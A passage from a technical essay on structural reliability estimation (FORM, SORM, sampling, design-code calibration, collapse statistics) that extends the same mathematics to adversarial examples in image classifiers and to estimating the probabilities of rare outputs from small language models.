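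| With scaled boundary | $1.55 \times 10^{-5}$ | 7,321 | $7.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5,456 |
| Extrapolated | $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2,367 | $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2,523 |

Ordinary subset simulation works well on the oscillator despite the 1,501 inputs, so the counterexamples don't show that it usually fails. The extrapolation is less convincing, because its estimate for the oscillator is 44% too low with 15 values of $\lambda$ and, with eight values, is $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, about a sixth of the correct value. Scaling the boundary can also mislead when the failure region is surrounded by safe inputs, because doubling the standard deviations can scatter samples past the region and make failure less likely.

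These tests come from people proposing a new method, so a comparison on shared problems is more useful. Beck and Zuev point to a 2007 benchmark by Schuëller and Pradlwarter that included line sampling and several forms of subset simulation. Beck and Zuev report that, on the benchmark's dynamic problems, a hybrid of splitting and subset simulation was slightly more accurate than standard subset simulation for the same amount of computing.

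### Building SORM into the sampler

In *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021), Breitung calls subset simulation "a disguised importance sampling method", because it is a way of finding the neighbourhoods of the design points. Breitung proposes finding those points directly with FORM and SORM, then improving the estimate with importance sampling.

Li and colleagues develop this combination in detail. Their first improvement uses SORM as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that varies together with the one being estimated. For each draw, they calculate the weighted contribution $X_i$ from the true boundary and a similar contribution $Y_i$ from SORM's paraboloid. The average of $Y$ is known from a formula, so

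$$p \approx p_{\text{SORM}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(X_i - Y_i)$$

Here $p_{\text{SORM}}$ is Breitung's formula with $\Phi(-\beta)$ replaced by its approximation $\varphi(\beta)/\beta$. The sampler now estimates only SORM's error, so the random variation is much smaller when the paraboloid fits well. In practice they also multiply the correction by a factor fitted to the draws, and this factor approaches 1 for rare events. The theoretical variance of $Y$ is infinite because of extremely distant draws, but these become less likely as the event gets rarer.

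The second improvement draws most samples an exponentially distributed distance beyond the paraboloid, with a sideways spread adjusted for curvature. It draws a small share below the paraboloid, because the true failure region may extend there and missing that part would bias the estimate.

They test both on the height of a wave under random forcing, with 2,000 inputs. The relative errors for 10,000 draws are:

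| Sampler | $p \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $p \approx 3 \times 10^{-154}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the design point | 6.6% | 14.1% |
| With SORM control variate | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| With reshaped draws | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Blend of old and new draws, with control variate | 2.3% | 0.7% |

The errors barely change between 1,000 and 4,000 inputs. At the probabilities that matter to engineers, the gain is smaller than in the last column but still useful. Cutting the error from 6.6% to 2.3% reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of about nine. For a more common event (probability $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$), the reshaped draws were worse than the original ones because many failures were too far from the design point for the paraboloid to describe.

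All of these samplers still assume that one design point dominates, and Li and colleagues note that importance sampling can be worse than Monte Carlo if this assumption is false. In the wave problem, searches from different starting points found other local minima, all farther from the origin.

### When the sampler and FORM share a starting point

For the two-component system, FORM, importance sampling and line sampling can all give $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, because all three depend on the point $(5, 0)$. Their agreement is good evidence that the boundary near that point is flat and that the engineer has calculated its contribution correctly, but not that the rest of the boundary is farther away. Subset simulation is a more independent check because it doesn't use the design point, but it can still depend on the slope of $g$, as a search for that point does. On the metaball function, both subset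 simulation and the search missed the important region.

When two calculations have less in common, either can expose an error in the other. Rashki and colleagues also test the offset parabola with its top raised from 5 to 7. They quote an earlier Monte Carlo result of $3.54 \times 10^{-4}$, but their own simulations with 2 and 3 million samples give $1.27 \times 10^{-4}$, and their scaled-boundary version gives $1.36 \times 10^{-4}$. Applying SORM to the function as printed, at both design points, gives $3.45 \times 10^{-4}$. This supports the earlier figure and suggests that the new simulations used a different function or contained a mistake, even though they agreed with each other.

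An engineer can test for a missing region with relatively few runs by sampling around the origin with wider distributions, solely to see where failures occur. In the two-component system, doubling both standard deviations raises the probability of $u_2 < -4$ from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 44. With 200 such runs, the engineer would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure in the region that the other checks missed.

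## Errors in the probability model, and how design codes live with them

The sampling methods in the previous section check how accurately FORM and SORM integrate a given model, but they can't check the model's input distributions or the structural calculation behind $g$. If either is wrong, even an exact integral gives the wrong failure probability.

A modest error in the model can greatly change the estimated failure probability because $\Phi(-\beta)$ falls so steeply. At $\beta = 4.75$ the failure probability is one in a million. If the true index is 4.25, the probability is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, about ten times as high, and if it is 5.25, the probability is one-thirteenth as high. At $\beta = 3$, if the index is overestimated by the same 0.5, the true probability is 4.6 times the estimate.

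For the rope from the first section, a change of 0.5 in $\beta$ corresponds to 12.5 kN, or 6% of the mean resistance. An engineer who overestimates the mean resistance by that much gets a failure probability seven times too low.

### The tail of one load

Here are three distributions with the same mean and standard deviation as the rope's load (100 and 15 kN), and the failure probability that each gives when the resistance stays normal:

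| Load distribution | 1-in-10-year load (kN) | 1-in-100-year load | 1-in-10,000-year load | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 119 | 135 | 156 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Lognormal | 120 | 140 | 172 | $9.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Gumbel | 120 | 147 | 201 | $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The three distributions give once-in-ten-years loads within about 1 kN of each other, but the highest failure probability is 15 times the lowest. In the Gumbel case, the rope typically fails under a load of around 166 kN, which is exceeded about once in 500 years. Few records of wind or snow are that long, so the engineer has to rely on the formula for the tail.

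Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, identified this arbitrary choice of distribution as one factor limiting the use of reliability theory in design, especially when engineers need high reliability and have little data. Ditlevsen and Madsen similarly argue that all models that fit the available information should ideally give about the same failure probability, but that this is harder to achieve for smaller probabilities. They conclude that design codes should at least prescribe the tails of the distributions.

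The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body that drafts a model code for such calculations, follows this approach. Its *Reliability* tells engineers to use standardised distribution types, and to use others only in special situations, after testing them on representative data.

Choosing a larger standard deviation isn't always cautious. *Sensitivity Weaknesses in Application of Some Statistical Distributions in 1st-Order Reliability Methods* (Sorensen and Enevoldsen, 1993) gives examples in which a larger standard deviation with the same mean increases $\beta$. This can happen when a load is very skewed. Suppose a load is lognormal and failure occurs at twice its mean. Raising the standard deviation from 1.7 to 7.3 times the mean raises $\beta$ from 1.18 to 1.35, because keeping the mean fixed pushes most of the distribution towards zero.

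### Natural variability and lack of knowledge

Wind speeds vary from year to year, and the engineer may also be unsure of their long-run average. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classifies an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory otherwise. The classification therefore depends on the model. In Der Kiureghian's example, the wind speed at a building is aleatory if the engineer has only measurements, but partly epistemic if a physical model can predict it from atmospheric conditions.

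Der Kiureghian combines both kinds of uncertainty in a single failure probability, which then expresses the engineer's degree of belief. New information can therefore change the probability even though the structure stays the same. Ditlevsen and Madsen point out that the probability can fall even when the structure turns out to be weaker than expected. Suppose the engineer is unsure of the rope's mean resistance and represents this with an extra standard deviation of 20 kN. Then $\beta$ is 3.12. If tests remove this extra uncertainty by showing that the mean is 195 kN, 5 kN less than expected, $\beta$ rises to 3.8 and the failure probability falls by a factor of 12.

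A single failure probability also doesn't show how failures at different structures are related. Suppose 1,000 identical footbridges each have a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ per year. If this comes from natural variability that is independent between bridges, the owner can expect about 0.5 failures in 50 years, and more than a few would be very unlikely. But the same probability could also come from a 1% chance that the design formula is wrong and every bridge has a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ per year. The expected number of failures is the same, but there is a 1% chance of about 50 failures.

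The structural calculation is another source of uncertainty. Ditlevsen and Madsen report that, for 112 detailed calculations of steel column strength, most measured strengths were within 5% of the calculated values. A random error with a standard deviation of 5% of the rope's mean resistance (10 kN) would lower $\beta$ from 4 to 3.71 and triple the failure probability. The soil slope in an earlier section was even more sensitive to the choice of calculation.

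### Errors from surrogate models

A surrogate can be accurate on average and still put the failure boundary in the wrong place, because most of its training data usually comes from inputs far from failure. If the surrogate is wrong by $\varepsilon$ near the design point, the boundary moves by about $\varepsilon/\|\nabla g\|$ standard deviations. For the rope, $\|\nabla g\|$ is 25 kN. A surrogate that overestimates the margin near the design point by 5 kN, which is 5% of the average margin, raises $\beta$ to 4.2 and makes the estimated failure probability too low by a factor of 2.4.

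Tootchi and Du (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, try to include this error in the estimate. They use a Gaussian process, a surrogate that gives both a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for its error. They write the output as

$$\mu(x) + u\,\sigma(x)$$

where $u$ is a standard normal variable. FORM could treat $u$ as one more input, but $\sigma$ is almost zero near the training points, which creates sharp peaks in the failure boundary. Tootchi and Du instead fix $u$ at a small number of values, typically 5 to 20, run FORM or SORM at each, and take a weighted average of the results.

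In their simplest example, the true failure probability is $4.0 \times 10^{-3}$. They train a surrogate on three points, all far from the boundary. Monte Carlo simulation on this surrogate, including its uncertainty, gives $8.5 \times 10^{-4}$, a little over a fifth of the true value. The weighted average matches that figure to within 1.3%, so it integrates the surrogate accurately but reproduces the surrogate's error. Treating $u$ as an extra input gives $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, which is a less accurate integral of the surrogate but happens to be closer to the true probability.

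As $u$ varies, the failure probability has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so the engineer can see that the estimate is unreliable. However, the true value is almost four standard deviations above the mean, so the uncertainty calculated from the surrogate is also too small. With more training points, including one closer to the boundary, the estimate is $5.1 \times 10^{-3}$, which is 28% too high, while the calculated standard deviation is 12% of the mean.

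The other approach is to reduce the error near the failure boundary. *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) first fits a surrogate to the whole input space, then fits a more accurate one in a buffer zone around the predicted failure boundary. In a test with one input, five runs of the model give a failure probability 6.8% too low, and six more runs in the buffer zone reduce the error to 1.6%. In a test with two inputs, adding 17 runs to the original 40 reduces the error from 3.5% to 0.4%.

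Some error remains in the first test because the zone doesn't fully enclose the true boundary. Widening the zone removes this error, but an engineer who doesn't know the true boundary can't be sure the zone is wide enough. The failure probabilities in these tests are also 15% and 2.5%, so ordinary samples include many failures. For a probability of $10^{-6}$, the first surrogate would have to locate a boundary far from nearly all of its data.

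### Calculated probabilities and actual collapses

We can compare calculated failure probabilities with how often structures collapse. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, gives the median of each for several types of structure, per year:

| Structure | Calculated failure probability | Observed collapse frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.7 |
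| Dams | $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.2 |
| Tunnels | $5.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.7 |
| Buildings | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3.2 |
| Wind turbines | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.3 |

The agreement is surprisingly good, though the calculated probabilities are slightly too high. Proske attributes the difference to "implicit safety", meaning quality control and cautious assumptions that the calculations leave out.

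However, the medians hide enormous variation. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, collected calculated probabilities from 21 publications, ranging from $10^{-19}$ to $10^{-1}$ per year. They caution that these publications don't represent the building stock. Collapse frequency and calculated failure probability also refer to different events. A calculated failure usually means that one part of a structure exceeds one limit, which may not bring the building down.

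The observed frequency for buildings also excludes earthquakes and floods. Proske and Schmid estimate that including them would make it 3 to 20 times higher and raise the median calculated probability to $6 \times 10^{-4}$. The ratio would then be between about 9 and 60. (They give a lower limit for the ratio just below 1, apparently because of a misplaced power of ten.) The table is therefore weak evidence that the calculation for any particular structure is accurate.

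### Human error

Most reliability calculations leave out gross errors, which are mistakes in design, construction or use. Love and colleagues (2011) cite a 1976 study by Matousek and Schneider for the finding that gross errors can cause 80 to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other structures. If so, a calculation that accounted perfectly for every other cause would still give a failure probability five to ten times too low.

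Ditlevsen and Madsen explain that engineers usually omit these mistakes because they are hard to describe with a probability distribution. One of their examples is misjudging how the surrounding structure supports a column. The strength of a slender column depends on its effective length, which is twice the actual length if the base is fixed and the top is free to move. An engineer who uses the actual length in that case overestimates the strength fourfold, far more than any realistic variation in the steel would change it. Ditlevsen and Madsen recommend preventing such mistakes by checking the structural analysis.

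The calculations omit human mistakes, the main cause of failure, yet still give probabilities above the observed frequencies. One possible explanation is that they also count many failures that would not cause a collapse, which offsets the omission.

The 80 to 90% figure may also be out of date. Proske finds that poor design and quality control now play a minor role in industrialised countries, and that floods and earthquakes cause the vast majority of collapses. But the classification partly depends on judgment. If a bridge's foundations wash away, both a flood and a design error may have caused the collapse.

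Attempts to include human error in the calculation have produced inconsistent results. In the three such publications that Proske and Schmid collected, the failure probabilities range from $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8.6 \times 10^{-2}$ per year.

### How codes use the reliability index

Engineers seldom run FORM to design an ordinary building. Vrouwenvelder (2014) notes that they mostly apply reliability theory through "semi-probabilistic" procedures, in which the code supplies safety factors and the engineer does a conventional calculation. EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, sets a target of $\beta = 3.8$ for ordinary structures over 50 years, which is a failure probability of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ per year.

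The design point links the target to the safety factors. For the rope, with $\beta = 4$, resistance and load are both 136 kN at the design point. Suppose a code defines the nominal strength as the value that 95% of ropes exceed (167 kN) and the nominal load as the value that the load stays below 95% of the time (125 kN). Dividing the nominal strength by 1.23 and multiplying the nominal load by 1.09 gives 136 kN for both. An engineer who applies these two factors to a similar rope therefore gets a reliability index of about 4 without calculating any probabilities.

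Code committees set their target $\beta$ by calculating it for existing structures that the profession already considers safe enough. They then choose factors that give new designs a similar $\beta$. Ditlevsen and Madsen point out that this target depends on the probability model used to calculate it. They think the probabilities have limited predictive power and use them mainly to rank designs, as the National Bureau of Standards did with its "notional" probabilities.

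The argument for this approach is that errors common to the old and new designs largely cancel. If the committee uses a load distribution with too thin a tail, the reliability index is too high for both. Ditlevsen and Madsen compare the approach to testing the strength of materials, where laboratories can compare results only if they use the same test. The cancellation also makes Rackwitz's tolerance of FORM's approximation error easier to accept, if the error is similar for all the designs.

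### When the comparison fails

The errors don't cancel if the designs depend on the uncertain inputs to different degrees. Suppose a second rope has a less variable strength, with a mean of 163 kN and a standard deviation of 5 kN. If the load is normal, both ropes have $\beta = 4$. If the load actually follows the Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the first rope's failure probability is $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$ and the second's is $2.8 \times 10^{-3}$, six times as high. The load accounts for 36% of the variance of the first rope's margin but 90% of the second's, so an error in the load's tail affects the second much more. A committee that calibrated its code on the first type of rope would therefore approve a much less safe design of the second.

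*Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* finds that the standard's main formula for combining loads usually reaches the target reliability, but a permitted alternative can fall below it, especially when the strength of the material varies a lot. It also finds that the reliability level depends strongly on the statistical models.

A notional probability is also unsuitable for calculating costs. To minimise a structure's lifetime cost, engineers multiply the failure probability by the cost of failure, so a tenfold error in the probability causes a tenfold error in the expected cost of failure. *Correction of collapse probability of bridges* criticises the literature for using the probability this way while denying that it has any connection with observed collapses. The paper proposes correction factors derived from collapse statistics.

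Existing practice offers little guidance for new kinds of structure, because calibrating to it can't reveal a failure mechanism that engineers haven't yet encountered. Proske gives the example of France, where engineers built more than 200 cable bridges within a few years of 1830. The boom ended after one of them, the Basse-Chaîne bridge, collapsed in 1850 and killed over 200 people.

Ditlevsen and Madsen accept that a code's ranking of designs should be testable. The only strategy they can suggest is for committees to reduce the required reliability gradually until enough real structures have failed to provide a test, which would take a very long time. Ben-Haim (1994), in *A Non-Probabilistic Concept of Reliability*, rejects probability as the measure of reliability, partly because it is sensitive to the load distribution. He instead measures how much uncertainty a structure can tolerate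 before it fails. This avoids choosing a tail for the distribution, but doesn't give the probability that the uncertainty will exceed the tolerable amount.

### Equal probabilities, different severities

Even a correct failure probability does not describe how badly a structure fails. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, propose two additional measures. One is the mean failure point, which represents a typical failure rather than the edge of the failure region. In the practical version, this is the point nearest the origin where $g$ equals its average value among failures.

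The other measure is the buffered reliability index. They raise the failure threshold from zero to a level $\bar{y}$ at which the average of $g$ below the threshold is exactly zero:

$$E[g \mid g \le \bar{y}] = 0, \qquad \bar{p} = P(g \le \bar{y}), \qquad \beta_{\text{buffered}} = -\Phi^{-1}(\bar{p})$$

It takes more near-failures to balance more severe failures, so $\bar{p}$ is larger when failures are more severe. For the rope, the threshold is about 6 kN, which lowers the index from 4 to 3.76 and makes $\bar{p}$ about 2.6 times the failure probability.

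Their example compares two structures with the same resistance and the same failure probability, $2.45 \times 10^{-4}$. One has a lognormal load, and the other has a load with a heavier tail. Both have an ordinary index of 3.486, but their buffered indices are 3.208 and 3.194 respectively. The structure with the heavier-tailed load therefore ranks as less safe, as it should if large overloads do more damage. But the buffered probabilities differ by only about 5%, much less than the factor of 15 that the choice of load distribution caused for the rope.

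The buffered index also lacks the invariance that Hasofer and Lind introduced, because it depends on the size of $g$ as well as its sign. If the margin has an exponential tail, the buffered probability is 2.7 times the failure probability for $g = R - S$, but 4.9 times for $g = (R-S)^3$. Engineers can avoid this arbitrariness only if $g$ measures damage. A shortfall in strength may not measure it, since a rope breaks completely whether it is 1 kN or 50 kN too weak.

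## The same construction in neural networks and language models

A neural network is easier to analyse than a building in one respect, because standard software computes its output and the exact gradient with respect to every input in a fraction of a second. Researchers can therefore search for design points in networks with thousands of inputs. They can still miss design points or rely on doubtful input distributions, and language models are harder still because their inputs are words instead of numbers.

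### The smallest change that fools a classifier

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, computes a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose that a camera adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Dividing the errors by $\sigma$ gives standard normal variables $u$, so the inputs need no further transform. The limit-state function is

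$$g(u) = \text{score of the correct label} - \text{highest score of any other label}$$

The nearest failure point is then the smallest change to the image that produces a wrong label. Machine-learning researchers call an image with a small, deliberate change of this kind an adversarial example, and they call an algorithm that searches for one an adversarial attack. If the smallest change has length $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), the reliability index is $\beta = \delta/\sigma$.

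If a picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and $\delta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, then $\beta = 4$ and FORM gives a failure probability of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The adversarial change is only about 0.07 per pixel if it is spread evenly, while the random errors are typically around 0.5 per pixel and have a total length of about 14. Random noise seven times as large as the adversarial change therefore almost never fools the classifier, because hardly any of the noise points in the direction of that change.

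With ten possible labels, a classifier can be wrong in nine ways, and each can have its own design point. If the scores are linear in the pixels, the nine boundaries are planes and the safe region is convex. FORM at the nearest boundary then gives a lower bound on the failure probability, and the sum of the nine FORM probabilities gives an upper bound. In a real network the boundaries bend, but SORM may not correct for this. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. The scores of such a network are linear except at kinks, so the second derivatives at a typical design point are all zero and SORM gives the same answer as FORM.

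### Attacks as a way to search

Engineers can use an adversarial attack instead of HL-RF to find the design point. Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package for estimating how often noise makes a network fail, offers Monte Carlo simulation, FORM and importance sampling. The last two need a design point, and the user can choose from several search methods, including a Newton search and ready-made adversarial attacks.

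Most attacks look for any adversarial example, and the one they find may not be the nearest. If an attack in the digit example returns a change of length 2.2 instead of 2, $\beta$ becomes 4.4 and FORM's estimate falls to $5.4 \times 10^{-6}$, about six times too low for a flat boundary. Importance sampling tolerates this error better, because its draws still land near the boundary and the weights correct for the wrong centre.

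Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, combine the two by using attacks to find vulnerable regions and then sampling there. They compare this method with FORM, SORM and a cross-entropy sampler on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and report accurate estimates for a variety of networks. They acknowledge that the method depends on an effective attack and can't handle data with very many dimensions, such as ImageNet's photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while networks for ImageNet commonly take about 150,000.

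The limit on dimensions isn't specific to their sampler. Tit's doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), describes how traditional reliability methods are difficult to apply to the high-dimensional data typical of deep learning. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) criticised earlier rare-event methods for treating classifiers as black boxes and ignoring their gradients. Gradients make the search for failures faster, but they don't show whether it has found every important failure region.

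### Finding every point that matters

For some networks, an exact solver can settle this. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), Bai, Huang and colleagues look for dominating points, a concept from large deviation theory. These are failure points $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ chosen so that every failure $u$ is on the far side of the plane through at least one of them:

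$$a_i \cdot u \ge \|a_i\|^2 \quad \text{for some } i$$

A network with only two ReLUs shows how the search works. Let

$$g(u) = 6 - \max(0, u_1) - \max(0, u_2)$$

The solver needs each ReLU as a set of linear conditions. For $y = \max(0, z)$, with $z$ known to be between $-M$ and $M$, these are

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le Mb, \quad y \le z + M(1-b)$$

where $b$ is either 0 or 1. Setting $b = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $b = 0$ forces $y = 0$. Minimising the distance $\|u\|$ under these conditions and $g \le 0$ is a mixed integer program, a type of problem that standard solvers can solve exactly. A solver works through the possible settings of the $b$'s, discarding whole groups that can't contain a nearer point, and so proves that its answer is the nearest failure.

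Here the first answer is $(3, 3)$, at a distance of 4.24. The next step is to add the condition $u_1 + u_2 < 6$, which excludes everything beyond the plane through that point, and solve again. This gives $(6, 0)$, and repeating the step gives $(0, 6)$. After that, no failure satisfies all the conditions, so the list is complete. A gradient search would not have stopped at either of the last two points, because neither is a local minimum of the distance.

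The complete list gives two guarantees that a list of design points from repeated searches doesn't. The half-spaces beyond the planes together contain the whole failure region, so the sum of $\Phi(-\|a_i\|)$ is an upper bound on the failure probability. For the two-ReLU network this bound is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and it is almost exact. The second guarantee concerns importance sampling. If the draws come in equal shares from normal distributions centred on the $m$ points, no failure can have a weight above

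$$m\,e^{-\beta^2/2}$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest of the distances. This rules out the extremely rare failures with enormous weights that made the error estimate meaningless in the two-component system.

If the list is incomplete, neither guarantee holds. In the 100-input box, 1,000 draws centred on only 20 of the 200 faces would usually miss the other 180 and underestimate the failure probability tenfold, with a small error bar. Arief, Cen and colleagues, who estimate the risk of rare failures in self-driving cars, warn that rarity can lead to serious underestimates that are hard to detect.

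Bai and colleagues cover several common types of layer, as well as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Network size is more limiting than the type of layer or model. A hundred ReLUs have about $10^{30}$ possible on/off settings. Solvers skip most of them, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

A self-driving car in a simulator cannot be written as a mixed integer program. One possible workaround is to train a small network to separate safe simulator runs from failed ones, and find the dominating points of that network instead. The upper bound then applies to the car only if the network's failure region contains all of the car's failures. According to Arief and colleagues, the leading method with a correctness guarantee computes an upper bound under certain conditions, which limits its practical use.

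### Proved lines in place of a tangent

Another way to get a guarantee is to keep FORM's flat boundary but prove that it is on the safe side of the true one. Weng and colleagues took this approach in *PROVEN* (2018). FORM's tangent matches $g$ at one point, and elsewhere it may be above or below $g$. Verification methods for neural networks instead compute a linear function that stays below $g$ for every input in a chosen region:

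$$g(u) \ge c \cdot u + d$$

Such methods were developed to prove that no small change to an image can alter its label. With random noise, the same linear function gives a probability. If $g$ is zero or negative, then so is $c \cdot u + d$, and for standard normal noise this has probability $\Phi(-d/\|c\|)$. Adding the chance that the noise leaves the region gives a true upper bound:

$$p \le \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\|c\|}\right) + P(u \text{ outside the region})$$

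The first term has the same form as FORM's estimate, and $d/\|c\|$ takes the place of $\beta$.

The method starts with the individual ReLUs. If $z$ is between $-3.6$ and $3.6$, then $\max(0, z)$ is never above the line $0.5z + 1.8$, which joins the two ends of its graph. Substituting this for both ReLUs in the earlier network gives

$$g(u) \ge 2.4 - 0.5(u_1 + u_2)$$

The first term of the bound is therefore $\Phi(-3.39)$, or $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$. The chance that either input falls outside the range from $-3.6$ to $3.6$ is $6.4 \times 10^{-4}$, which brings the bound to about $10^{-3}$. The bound is valid, but it is 90 times the true probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Widening the range to $-4.5$ to $4.5$ makes inputs outside it much rarer, but it also loosens the lines, which raises the bound to 0.017.

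In a deeper network, each layer starts from the bounds of the layer before, so the gap tends to grow. The linear bounds take little computation, but the integer program gives a much tighter guarantee when the network is small enough for the program to be solved.

### Rare outputs of a language model

A language model's input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Replacing one token with another is a change with no obvious size, so there is no nearest failing prompt to look for. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead look for the design point inside the model.

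They define low-probability estimation as estimating how likely a model is to produce a given output, on prompts from a specified distribution, when ordinary sampling would almost never show that output. They study three small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), with one, two and four layers. The prompts are 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token is drawn independently. The eight prompt distributions include random hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. For each prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest logit. The rare event is that the model outputs a particular token.

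To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ prompts, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,536 runs. A token with a probability of $10^{-7}$ would appear in only about one in 150 samples of that size.

One of their baselines is essentially Cornell's index. It takes the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, computes the mean and standard deviation over many prompts, and treats the gap as normally distributed. Even with constants fitted to the true probabilities, this barely improved on estimating the same probability for every token.

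### A design point among the activations

Their main method for avoiding a search over prompts is Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Just before computing the logits, the model has reduced the prompt to a list of 512 numbers, its final activations $v$. The logits are linear in $v$. Wu and Hilton collect $v$ for 65,536 prompts, calculate the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and rescale:

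$$u = A^{-1}(v - \mu), \qquad AA^{\top} = \Sigma$$

Statisticians call this whitening. Each coordinate of $u$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and no two are correlated. Whitening extends Hasofer and Lind's rescaling to correlated inputs, and neither transformation makes the variables normal or independent.

The model outputs the target token if that token's logit is higher than each of the 48,261 others. Each comparison is a linear condition on $u$, so the region where the model outputs the target token is convex, with flat faces. Wu and Hilton look for the shortest vector in this region, which is its design point. They repeatedly choose a condition that the current vector violates and move to the nearest vector that satisfies it. Whenever all the conditions hold, they shrink the vector by 1% and continue. The search can't settle at a second design point, because a convex region has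 only one point nearest the origin.

At this stage FORM would report $\Phi(-\beta)$, which would be an upper bound if the activations were normal. Wu and Hilton use only the direction of the design point. They split every activation vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a part $b$ perpendicular to it, and then combine the $a$ from one prompt with the $b$ from another:

$$p \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i, j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ makes the target token win}\}$$

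The 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The computer can count the successful ones without checking each combination, because for a given $b$ the successful values of $a$ form a single interval, and sorting the $a$'s makes it easy to count those inside it. The method resembles line sampling, except that it uses the observed values of $a$ along each line instead of a normal distribution.

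Recombining helps most when $a$ and $b$ contribute about equally to the rare output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent normal variables. If the output depends on their sum, seeing an event with $p = 10^{-8}$ takes about $p^{-1/2} = 10{,}000$ runs. If one variable counts twice as much as the other, it takes about 28,000, and if only one counts, it takes 100 million. Since $a$ covers one dimension and $b$ covers 511, most directions would leave $a$ with almost no influence, but the direction of the design point gives $a$ an unusually large share.

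### Uncorrelated but not independent

The method assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a token wins only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually large, and each is large for one prompt in 10,000. Recombining them gives a probability of $10^{-8}$. The true probability is $10^{-4}$ if the same prompts make both large, and zero if different prompts do. In either case, $a$ and $b$ can have zero correlation over all the prompts.

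Wu and Hilton compare this method with two kinds of importance sampling. The simpler one changes the probability of each token at each position, using gradients to favour tokens that tend to raise the target's logit, but still draws the positions independently. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time, and spends more time on prompts $x$ with a high target logit $M_t(x)$:

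$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the prompt's original probability and the constant $T$ sets how strongly the walk favours high logits.

They score an estimate $\hat p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect answer. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. The average losses were:

| Layers | Best constant | Cornell-style baseline | Decomposition | Independent tokens | Random walk |
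|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The decomposition beat both importance samplers in only one of the 24 combinations of model and prompt distribution. With many more runs it improved, then leveled off while still worse than importance sampling. An unequal split between $a$ and $b$ would matter less as the sample grew, so Wu and Hilton attribute the plateau to the independence assumption. The random walk did best on the largest model, which they explain by the greater role of interactions between tokens.

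They still think methods that don't search for prompts are worth developing. One reason is that importance sampling would fail on a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed so that nobody can find an input for a given output. Treating the output as random gives the probability at once. Another reason is that developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to training on the failures already found, as developers do today, but a method based on activations might also reduce failures that nobody has found.

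### When the estimate is zero

Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton fitted a correction $\hat p \mapsto a\hat p^{\,c} + b$ for each method and prompt distribution before computing the losses in the table. The correction turns every zero into a sensible default value. It would not be possible in practice, because they fitted it using the true probabilities of other tokens.

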